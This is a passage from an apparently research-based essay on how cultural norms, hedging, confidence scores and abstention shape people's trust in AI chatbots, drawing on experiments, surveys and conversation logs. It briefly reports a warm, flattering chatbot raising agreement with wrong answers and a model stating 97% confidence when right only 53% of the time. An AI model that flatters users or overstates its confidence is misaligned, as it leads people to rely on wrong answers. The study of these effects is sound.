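One objection to adapting answers to a user's culture is that it could easily become stereotyping. An assistant can see what language someone writes in and perhaps which country they are in, but not what they expect from an answer. People also differ greatly in how they use the same assistant. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot and six difficult questions, and recorded which web pages they opened. Not counting other AI tools, 82 people consulted a web source for every question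 and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they looked. An assistant that chose its hedges by country would give the same hedges to people who always check and people who never do.

A warmer manner can make people rely on a chatbot more without making them more accurate. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Both chatbots gave wrong answers half of the time. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer and did not significantly improve accuracy. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot says.

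A developer who adapted an assistant to please people in each country could produce the same effect on a larger scale. The effect would be worst in a country with a strong norm of answering questions even when unsure, where users might prefer an assistant that never says "I don't know". That assistant would not make the admissions of ignorance that could protect them.

These objections are stronger against adapting an assistant to win approval than against adapting it so that people understand its warnings. Developers can tell which they have done with the measure from the puzzle experiment, which is the share of right answers that people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. A new Japanese phrase that increases this difference helps people choose which answers to rely on, but developers should drop one that only makes people accept more answers, right or wrong. Developers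 could avoid some of the stereotyping by letting users choose how explicitly the assistant warns them, though the default would still matter because many people never change their settings.

### Percentages and plain admissions of ignorance

An assistant that says "70% sure" instead of using an ambiguous phrase may still be misunderstood, although a percentage should mean the same in every language. Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misinterpret numerical uncertainty, and that people tend to find words more intuitive. Yates and colleagues warned that numbers could worsen misunderstandings between countries.

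The number also has to be accurate. In the puzzle game, GPT-4.1 gave its own choices an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of them were right. When Poelitz and colleagues asked the model separately how likely each piece was, its average confidence in its choice fell to a much more realistic 55%. But even these estimates were higher for a right choice than for a wrong one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

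Accurate confidence scores do not always improve people's decisions either. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people accepted AI advice more often when it came with a high confidence score. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases that the AI was unsure about. In an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers found that users can learn to correct for an AI that overstates its confidence, but they need to see how its answers turn out, and tourists who ask about a canyon don't see that until they arrive.

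A plain "I don't know" gives users no answer to rely on. This may matter more than how an answer is worded, because people find it hard to ignore an answer once they have it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Across five experiments with 3,132 people, those who had access to the model's answers almost stopped admitting ignorance.

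| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| Repeat with prepared AI answers | 44% | 3% |
| Money at stake, with a reminder before each question | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |

In one experiment, people with AI were right 10% of the time, compared with 28% for people without it, yet their average confidence was 76 rather than 30. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones made them ask the AI less often and answer more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI.

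None of these participants used an AI that admitted ignorance, so the experiments show the harm done by a wrong answer but only suggest what an AI would achieve by declining to answer. They don't compare countries, but the same design would suit a study of answering norms because it records when people themselves decline to answer. Where people rarely decline even without help, an assistant could not make them admit ignorance much less often, though it could still make them more confident in their guesses.

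Abstaining also deprives users of some right answers. In the puzzle experiment, the model's uncertainty flagged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. When these moves were hedged, participants accepted 41% of the wrong ones (about 12) and 49% of the right ones (about 6). If the model had abstained instead, they would have accepted none. Abstaining would therefore have been better if accepting a wrong move does more than about half as much harm as accepting a right one does good. That is surely the case for a hiker choosing a mountain path, but in a pub quiz that doesn't penalise wrong answers, a hedged guess is better.

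## Surveys, interviews and conversation records of AI users

Most experiments on reliance use a few tasks and participants from one or two countries. Surveys cover many more countries and can show where people say they trust AI most. But respondents usually describe how much they trust AI in general, not whether they trust a particular answer.

### Trust in AI in 47 countries

The largest of these surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that helped to fund it. It covered 48,340 adults in 47 countries, surveyed online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, and compares 17 emerging economies, such as India, Nigeria and Poland, with the advanced economies.

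| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 57% | 39% |
| Expect benefits from AI | 90% | 79% |
| Have experienced or observed benefits | 82% | 65% |
| Have had some AI training | 50% | 32% |
| Use AI at least every few months | 80% | 58% |
| Feel worried about AI | 56% | 64% |

About three in five people in emerging economies trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones, but trust varies widely within both groups. It ranges from 41% in Poland to 79% in Nigeria among the emerging economies, and from 25% in Finland to 54% in Norway among the advanced ones.

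In this survey, trusting AI means being willing to rely on its output or share information with it. The researchers counted only people who were at least "somewhat willing" as trusting, so those who chose the neutral midpoint (19% overall) counted as not trusting.

Each respondent answered questions about only one of four topics, chosen at random: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Only about 250 people per country were therefore asked about generative AI, which includes chatbots, so the margin of error for each country is about 6 points either way. Across all countries, 44% of those asked about generative AI were willing to trust it, compared with 52% for healthcare AI. Someone who is happy for a hospital to use AI on her scans, but has never used a chatbot, could count as trusting AI.

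#### Who relies on answers without checking?

The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% of employees rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Only employees, who made up about two-thirds of the survey sample, were asked this question, so the figure does not describe the public as a whole.

The figure also doesn't measure how often people skip the check or how much is at stake when they do. Skipping it matters less when an employee asks a chatbot to shorten an email than when they ask it for a tax deadline. But more than half of employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, which suggests that some of this reliance was misplaced.

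### Do answering norms explain the gap?

Gillespie and colleagues report no measure of answering norms, so using these norms to explain why trust is higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones requires assuming that people in emerging economies are more used to getting an answer to every question. If they are, their higher trust would fit the prediction that such people accept confident answers more readily, and count against the prediction that they discount them.

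Older studies of how people answer questions allow a rough comparison with trust in AI for a few countries. In the 1960s, Sicinski found that Norwegians tended to guess when French and Polish respondents said "don't know". Norwegians now trust AI more (54%) than Poles (41%) or the French (33%). Trust in AI is also higher in Türkiye, where students exaggerated their knowledge of mathematics, than in South Korea, Sweden or Finland, where students exaggerated little.

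These matches are weak evidence. With only three countries, the one that guesses most would also have the highest trust one time in three by chance. People who tend to choose high numbers on questionnaires could also seem both to exaggerate what they know and to trust AI, even if no norm favors answering over admitting ignorance.

The English-speaking countries provide a slightly better check, because translation cannot affect the comparison. The table shows Jerrim and colleagues' original overclaiming scores beside trust in AI. It uses England's overclaiming score for the United Kingdom.

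| Country | Overclaiming score | Willing to trust AI |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.30 | 34% |
| United States | 0.25 | 41% |
| Australia | 0.18 | 36% |
| New Zealand | 0.14 | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 0.09 | 42% |
| Ireland | −0.26 | 38% |

This comparison does not support the idea that countries where people claim more knowledge also trust AI more. Canadian students overclaimed most, yet Canadian adults are among the least trusting of the six groups. The comparison can't rule out a link, though, because it matches teenagers in 2012 with adults of all ages in 2024, and the differences in trust are small.

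Changes over time are harder to explain by culture. In the 17 countries also surveyed in late 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. It fell from 43% to 21% in Japan and from 67% to 53% in Brazil. Norms learned in childhood are unlikely to change that much in two years, but they could still affect how people react to news about AI or to mistakes they see it make.

#### Benefits and training

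In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people in emerging economies are motivated to trust and use AI because it offers them greater relative benefits. Individuals who expect or experience benefits do trust AI more, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.57.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap this could explain. Suppose that having experienced benefits raises the chance of trusting AI by the same number of points, *d*, in every country. Then

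points of the gap explained = (0.82 − 0.65) × *d*

If *d* is 50 points, benefits explain 8.5 of the 18 points. To explain the whole gap, *d* would have to be more than 100 points, which is impossible. But the size of the benefits may also matter, and a yes-or-no answer does not capture it. Trust could also lead to benefits, since people who already trust AI use it more and so have more chances to benefit.

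The same calculation suggests a smaller role for training. If trained people were 20 points more likely to trust AI, the difference in training would explain 3.6 points of the gap. Hungary fits this explanation poorly because it ranks last of the 47 countries for AI training, yet more than half of its respondents trust AI.

#### Income and weaker alternatives

Trust in AI is higher in the poorer group of countries, but within the survey, people with higher incomes trust AI more. So low income cannot explain the gap between the two groups of countries in any simple way.

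The quality of the alternatives might matter instead. Someone who lives a day's travel from a doctor has more reason to try a medical chatbot than someone who lives near a clinic. Gillespie and colleagues make a similar point about places with few medical professionals. But healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries, including many with plenty of doctors, so a shortage of doctors can't be the only reason people trust AI for healthcare. Researchers could compare people who live near a clinic with people in the same country who live far from one.

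People may also trust AI because they trust the institutions around it. In the researchers' statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust combined confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI with a belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate. A user who thinks the government would stop a dangerous product has a reason to rely on a chatbot, and that reason is unrelated to how strangers answer questions.

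#### Who answered, and how

The online sample probably exaggerates the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of data on AI, notes that respondents in Nigeria were more urban and more educated than the general population. It also notes that surveyed employees in emerging economies report more AI use, whereas population-wide data show adoption rising with national income.

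Sampling bias would have to be large to explain the whole gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies. If the survey reached only half the population of the emerging economies, and 57% of that half trusts AI, then trust in the other half would have to be only 21% for the overall figure to match the 39% in advanced economies. The gap also remained when the researchers adjusted for age and education, though people who join online panels may like technology more than others of the same age and education.

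How people answer surveys could also affect the result. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, should raise reports of both trust and worry. People in emerging economies reported less worry, so acquiescence cannot explain the whole pattern. Courtesy bias is harder to rule out, because respondents who want to please the researchers might report more trust and less worry.

Only 28% of respondents in Japan said they trusted AI, perhaps partly because some chose the neutral midpoint. In one comparison, East Asian students chose the middle of rating scales more often than Americans did. But 68% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, so a regional habit of choosing the middle cannot explain both results.

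### Newer surveys disagree about who trusts AI

The polling company Ipsos (2026) found that 63% of respondents in India fully trust AI to deliver without needing to verify its output. This finding fits poorly with the heading it appears under, "Trust, but Verify". The question also combines an attitude with a behaviour, so a person who trusts AI but checks its output out of habit has no clear way to answer.

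Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people online, all from the top group in a classification of Indian consumers. They are a poor guide to Indians in general and a worse one to people who have never used a chatbot. Nearly 80% were excited about AI, 63% were anxious about it, and 63% were willing to trust its output unchecked, so at least 26% were both anxious and willing to trust it unchecked. Someone can feel both ways, since they may fear losing their job to AI because it seems to work so well.

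Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* describes a survey of more than 4,500 people in Australia, Singapore and the large cities of India. Trust in AI translation was 64% in urban India, 38% in Singapore and 27% in Australia. Answers about a specific tool are easier to interpret than answers about AI in general. But people who often need to move between languages may value translation more, so its usefulness to them could explain much of the difference.

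Attitudes in India are also changing quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the share of Indians who were nervous about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country in a 30-country Ipsos survey. The share who were excited rose by only 2 points.

#### Students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan

Alkhamees, Alfageeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed computing students at four universities in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan. The students answered in Arabic. They did so in class, which avoids the bias of online panels towards people who volunteer for surveys. Of the 202 students who gave valid answers, 198 had used AI tools and rated their trust in the tools from 1 to 5.

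The students' average score was 3.11, close to the midpoint of 3. When asked whether they believe an AI's output when they are uncertain, 27% agreed and 49.5% disagreed. The researchers call this healthy scepticism, but students who know they should check their code may overstate how often they do.

The difference between men and women in Saudi Arabia was much larger than the difference between countries.

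| | Women | Men | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 2.54 | 3.42 | 2.93 |
| Kuwait | 3.07 | 3.35 | 3.20 |
| Jordan | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.24 |

Saudi men were the most trusting of the six groups and Saudi women the least, so Saudi Arabia would have ranked either first or last in a survey of only one sex.

Alkhamees and colleagues think the gap probably comes from separate education for men and women, which both Saudi universities practise and the other two do not. They may be right, but their design cannot separate this from other differences between the universities. The Saudi women were less confident about programming than the Saudi men and reported more trouble with English when using AI, and someone who struggles to read an answer has a good reason to trust it less.

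The assistants may also be less trustworthy in Arabic. Alkhamees and colleagues cite a study in which fluent Arabic speakers who prompted AI tools to write code succeeded 27% of the time, the lowest rate of the three language groups tested. Price can add to such differences. In another study they describe, 5.1% of computing students in Bangladesh paid for an AI subscription, compared with nearly 25% in the United States. A survey that asks both groups about "AI" may therefore be comparing opinions of different products.

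The students' answers also differ from those of the Saudi public. In the 47-country survey, 62% of Saudi respondents trusted AI, but the students' average trust rating was below the midpoint of the scale. People with a university education or AI training tended to trust AI more in that survey, so one might expect the students to trust it more than the public does. The students may have been thinking of code, which often fails visibly when it is wrong, and the public of AI in hospitals or chatbots in general.

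The ranking of India and the United States also reverses between surveys. In the 47-country survey, 76% of Indians trusted AI, compared with 41% of Americans. But Alkhamees and colleagues describe a survey by Amoozadeh and colleagues in which Indian students were more sceptical than American students that AI output matches a highly competent person's. A national ranking can therefore reverse when researchers ask a different group a different question.

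Alkhamees and colleagues conclude from this comparison that trust depends on culture. But neither their survey nor the 47-country one reports a direct measure of a cultural norm, so neither can show that people who hold a particular norm trust AI more. A survey could measure such a norm with as few as two questions, one about how embarrassing it would be to tell a stranger "I don't know" and one about how often passers-by give directions they are unsure of.

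### Faith and forgiveness in India and the United States

Before ChatGPT, researchers in India had already noticed unusually high trust in AI. They reported in 2022 on 32 interviews and a survey of 459 people, of whom 79.2% accepted AI decisions. They argued that AI had a kind of authority, meaning that people saw its influence over their actions as legitimate without much evidence that it worked. Users showed four attitudes:

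- faith in the system
- forgiveness when it failed
- blaming themselves for its failures
- gratitude for what it did

The prestige of technology seems to explain most of this better than a norm about answering does. The survey figure concerns decisions, and accepting an AI's decision about a loan, for example, is different from believing its answer to a question. Self-blame is especially hard to explain by experience with people who guess. A traveller who knows that passers-by invent directions will suspect the passer-by if the directions turn out to be wrong, but a user who blames himself assumes that the system was right and that he used it badly.

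Gratitude and forgiveness are more ambiguous. People who value a reply as an act of kindness might thank a stranger for trying to give directions and forgive wrong ones, and they might treat an assistant the same way. But users might equally be grateful for a free service, or forgive a new technology because they expect it to improve.

Recent interviews suggest that users outside India also forgive chatbots' mistakes. For *Where Information Comes From*, CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, interviewed people in the United States and India who use chatbots every week and follow the news. Participants shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. When a chatbot gave a wrong answer, people in both countries gently told it off and asked again. Well over half had received inaccurate information at least once but kept using chatbots.

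The interviewees were far less patient with the news media. Those in India were all negative about television news, and many used chatbots to avoid its bias. This is evidence against the idea that people generally accept whatever answer they are given, since they should then accept what a newsreader tells them too. It is consistent with the idea that people judge an assistant against the alternatives they have.

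A direct test would be to give people the same confident answer from a chatbot, a shopkeeper and a newspaper. If technology has special prestige, they should believe the chatbot more than the other two. If a norm makes them reluctant to question anyone, they should also accept the shopkeeper's answer readily.

#### When people check

Interviewees in both countries tended to check an answer either because it contradicted what they already believed or because a mistake would have serious consequences. One person in India checked whether ChatGPT's answers about gold prices matched their own thinking. Others confirmed legal information with official sources.

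The first reason offers users little protection on obscure subjects, where answering norms should matter most. One interviewee noticed when an assistant gave last year's football fixtures, but a tourist who has never heard of a canyon has no prior belief to check the answer against.

Links could help in such cases, but most interviewees took them as a sign that the answer was accurate and seldom opened them. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". The most common way of checking was to ask a second chatbot. This can reveal a mistake if the two disagree, but both may repeat the same error if they learned from the same wrong web page.

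The interviews also give mixed evidence on whether people apply conversational norms to machines. Many interviewees talked about what a chatbot "knows" or "thinks", and they corrected it much as they might correct a colleague. But one person in India called chatbots "nothing but a library". Someone who sees a chatbot this way has no reason to expect it to hide its ignorance to save face.

CNTI gives no percentages because its interviews cannot show how common each habit is. The interviews show that some Americans also forgive chatbots, but not whether Indians do so more often. All the interviewees were regular users, so anyone who gave up on chatbots after a bad answer would be missing.

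### What users write after an answer

Conversation records show how users behave without relying on their own descriptions. Biswas and Lin studied 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from an assistant. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer, while in the rest the user carried on without visibly doing either.

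The conversations came from two collections. The rate was 30.3% in chats that people had chosen to share publicly and 25.2% in chats that people had agreed to have recorded. Publicly shared chats may contain more arguments than usual, since people like to post an assistant's mistakes.

#### What goes with checking

Biswas and Lin found only a weak connection between expressions of doubt in an answer and what users did next. When an answer contained a hedge, the ratio of users' checks to acceptances was 1.10 times as high as when it did not, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.04 times as high.

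Suppose, for illustration, that users accept 72 of every 100 unhedged answers, check 14 and challenge 14. With a hedge, the share they check or challenge rises only from 28% to about 29%. Real users therefore seem to say little in response to hedges, even though experiments show that hedges can change what people rely on. Users may check elsewhere or ignore the answer without saying so, which the records would not show.

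Refusals were much more strongly associated with checks and challenges. With a refusal, checks were 1.83 times as frequent relative to acceptances, and challenges 2.09 times. In the same illustration, users would check or challenge about 43% of the time. When users had opened the conversation by looking for information, refusals were associated particularly with challenges (2.93 times).

This is only tentative evidence that people dislike an assistant that doesn't answer, even in English. The count includes safety refusals, and a user who thinks a safety rule has misfired has good reason to object. Refusals were also rare, with 2,159 among the cases studied.

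How often users checked or challenged answers also varied with the subject. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, Biswas and Lin identified the tenth in which users did this most often. This group included 14.0% of conversations about technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing. Users may notice faults more easily in code because it can produce error messages. If people in one country use assistants mainly for code and people in another mainly for letters, the first group will seem more sceptical even if both have the same norms.

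Checking was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the relevant answers, so a country's average could depend heavily on a few persistent questioners.

About 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. The records may be missing some links that users saw. Still, many interviewees treated links as proof, and a user who treats the mention of an expert the same way will often have no link to check.

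#### Could the records compare countries?

Biswas and Lin used only English conversations and, in one of the two collections, only those from the United States. They therefore could not measure differences between languages, and they did not compare countries. Their selection of American users suggests that at least one collection includes some information about location, so a comparison between countries may be possible.

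A comparison of conversation records across cultures would have to allow for differences in politeness. A Japanese user who thinks an answer is wrong might write that he may have misunderstood, which a program could count as acceptance. Biswas and Lin used an AI model to sort users' replies. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed. If it missed more in languages where people disagree indirectly, speakers of those languages would appear more trusting than they are.

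Researchers could reduce this problem by asking a sample of users, soon after the conversation, whether they believed the answer and whether they looked it up.

### Testing "I don't know" in daily use

A field trial could go further and track what people do after an assistant admits ignorance. For example, when a farming assistant cannot identify a disease from a farmer's description, it could say that it doesn't know and give the number of a local adviser in a random half of cases. In the other half, it could give its best guess with a clear warning and the same number.

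The researchers would record whether the farmer called the adviser, what he sprayed and whether he used the assistant again. They would also ask beforehand how he expects a neighbour to respond to a question the neighbour can't answer. If farmers who expect a guess are more likely than others to abandon the assistant after an "I don't know", that would support the prediction that they prefer a source that always answers. If they instead rely more on its later answers, they have probably learned from the admission that it doesn't guess.

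The trial would need to track farmers who stop using the assistant. Otherwise, those most annoyed by "I don't know" would disappear from the records, and abstention would look more popular than it was. A trial of a health assistant would need more care, because even a hedged guess about a child's fever could delay treatment. Researchers could avoid that risk by having the assistant abstain every time and varying only whether it apologises, explains what information is missing, or otherwise changes how it declines.
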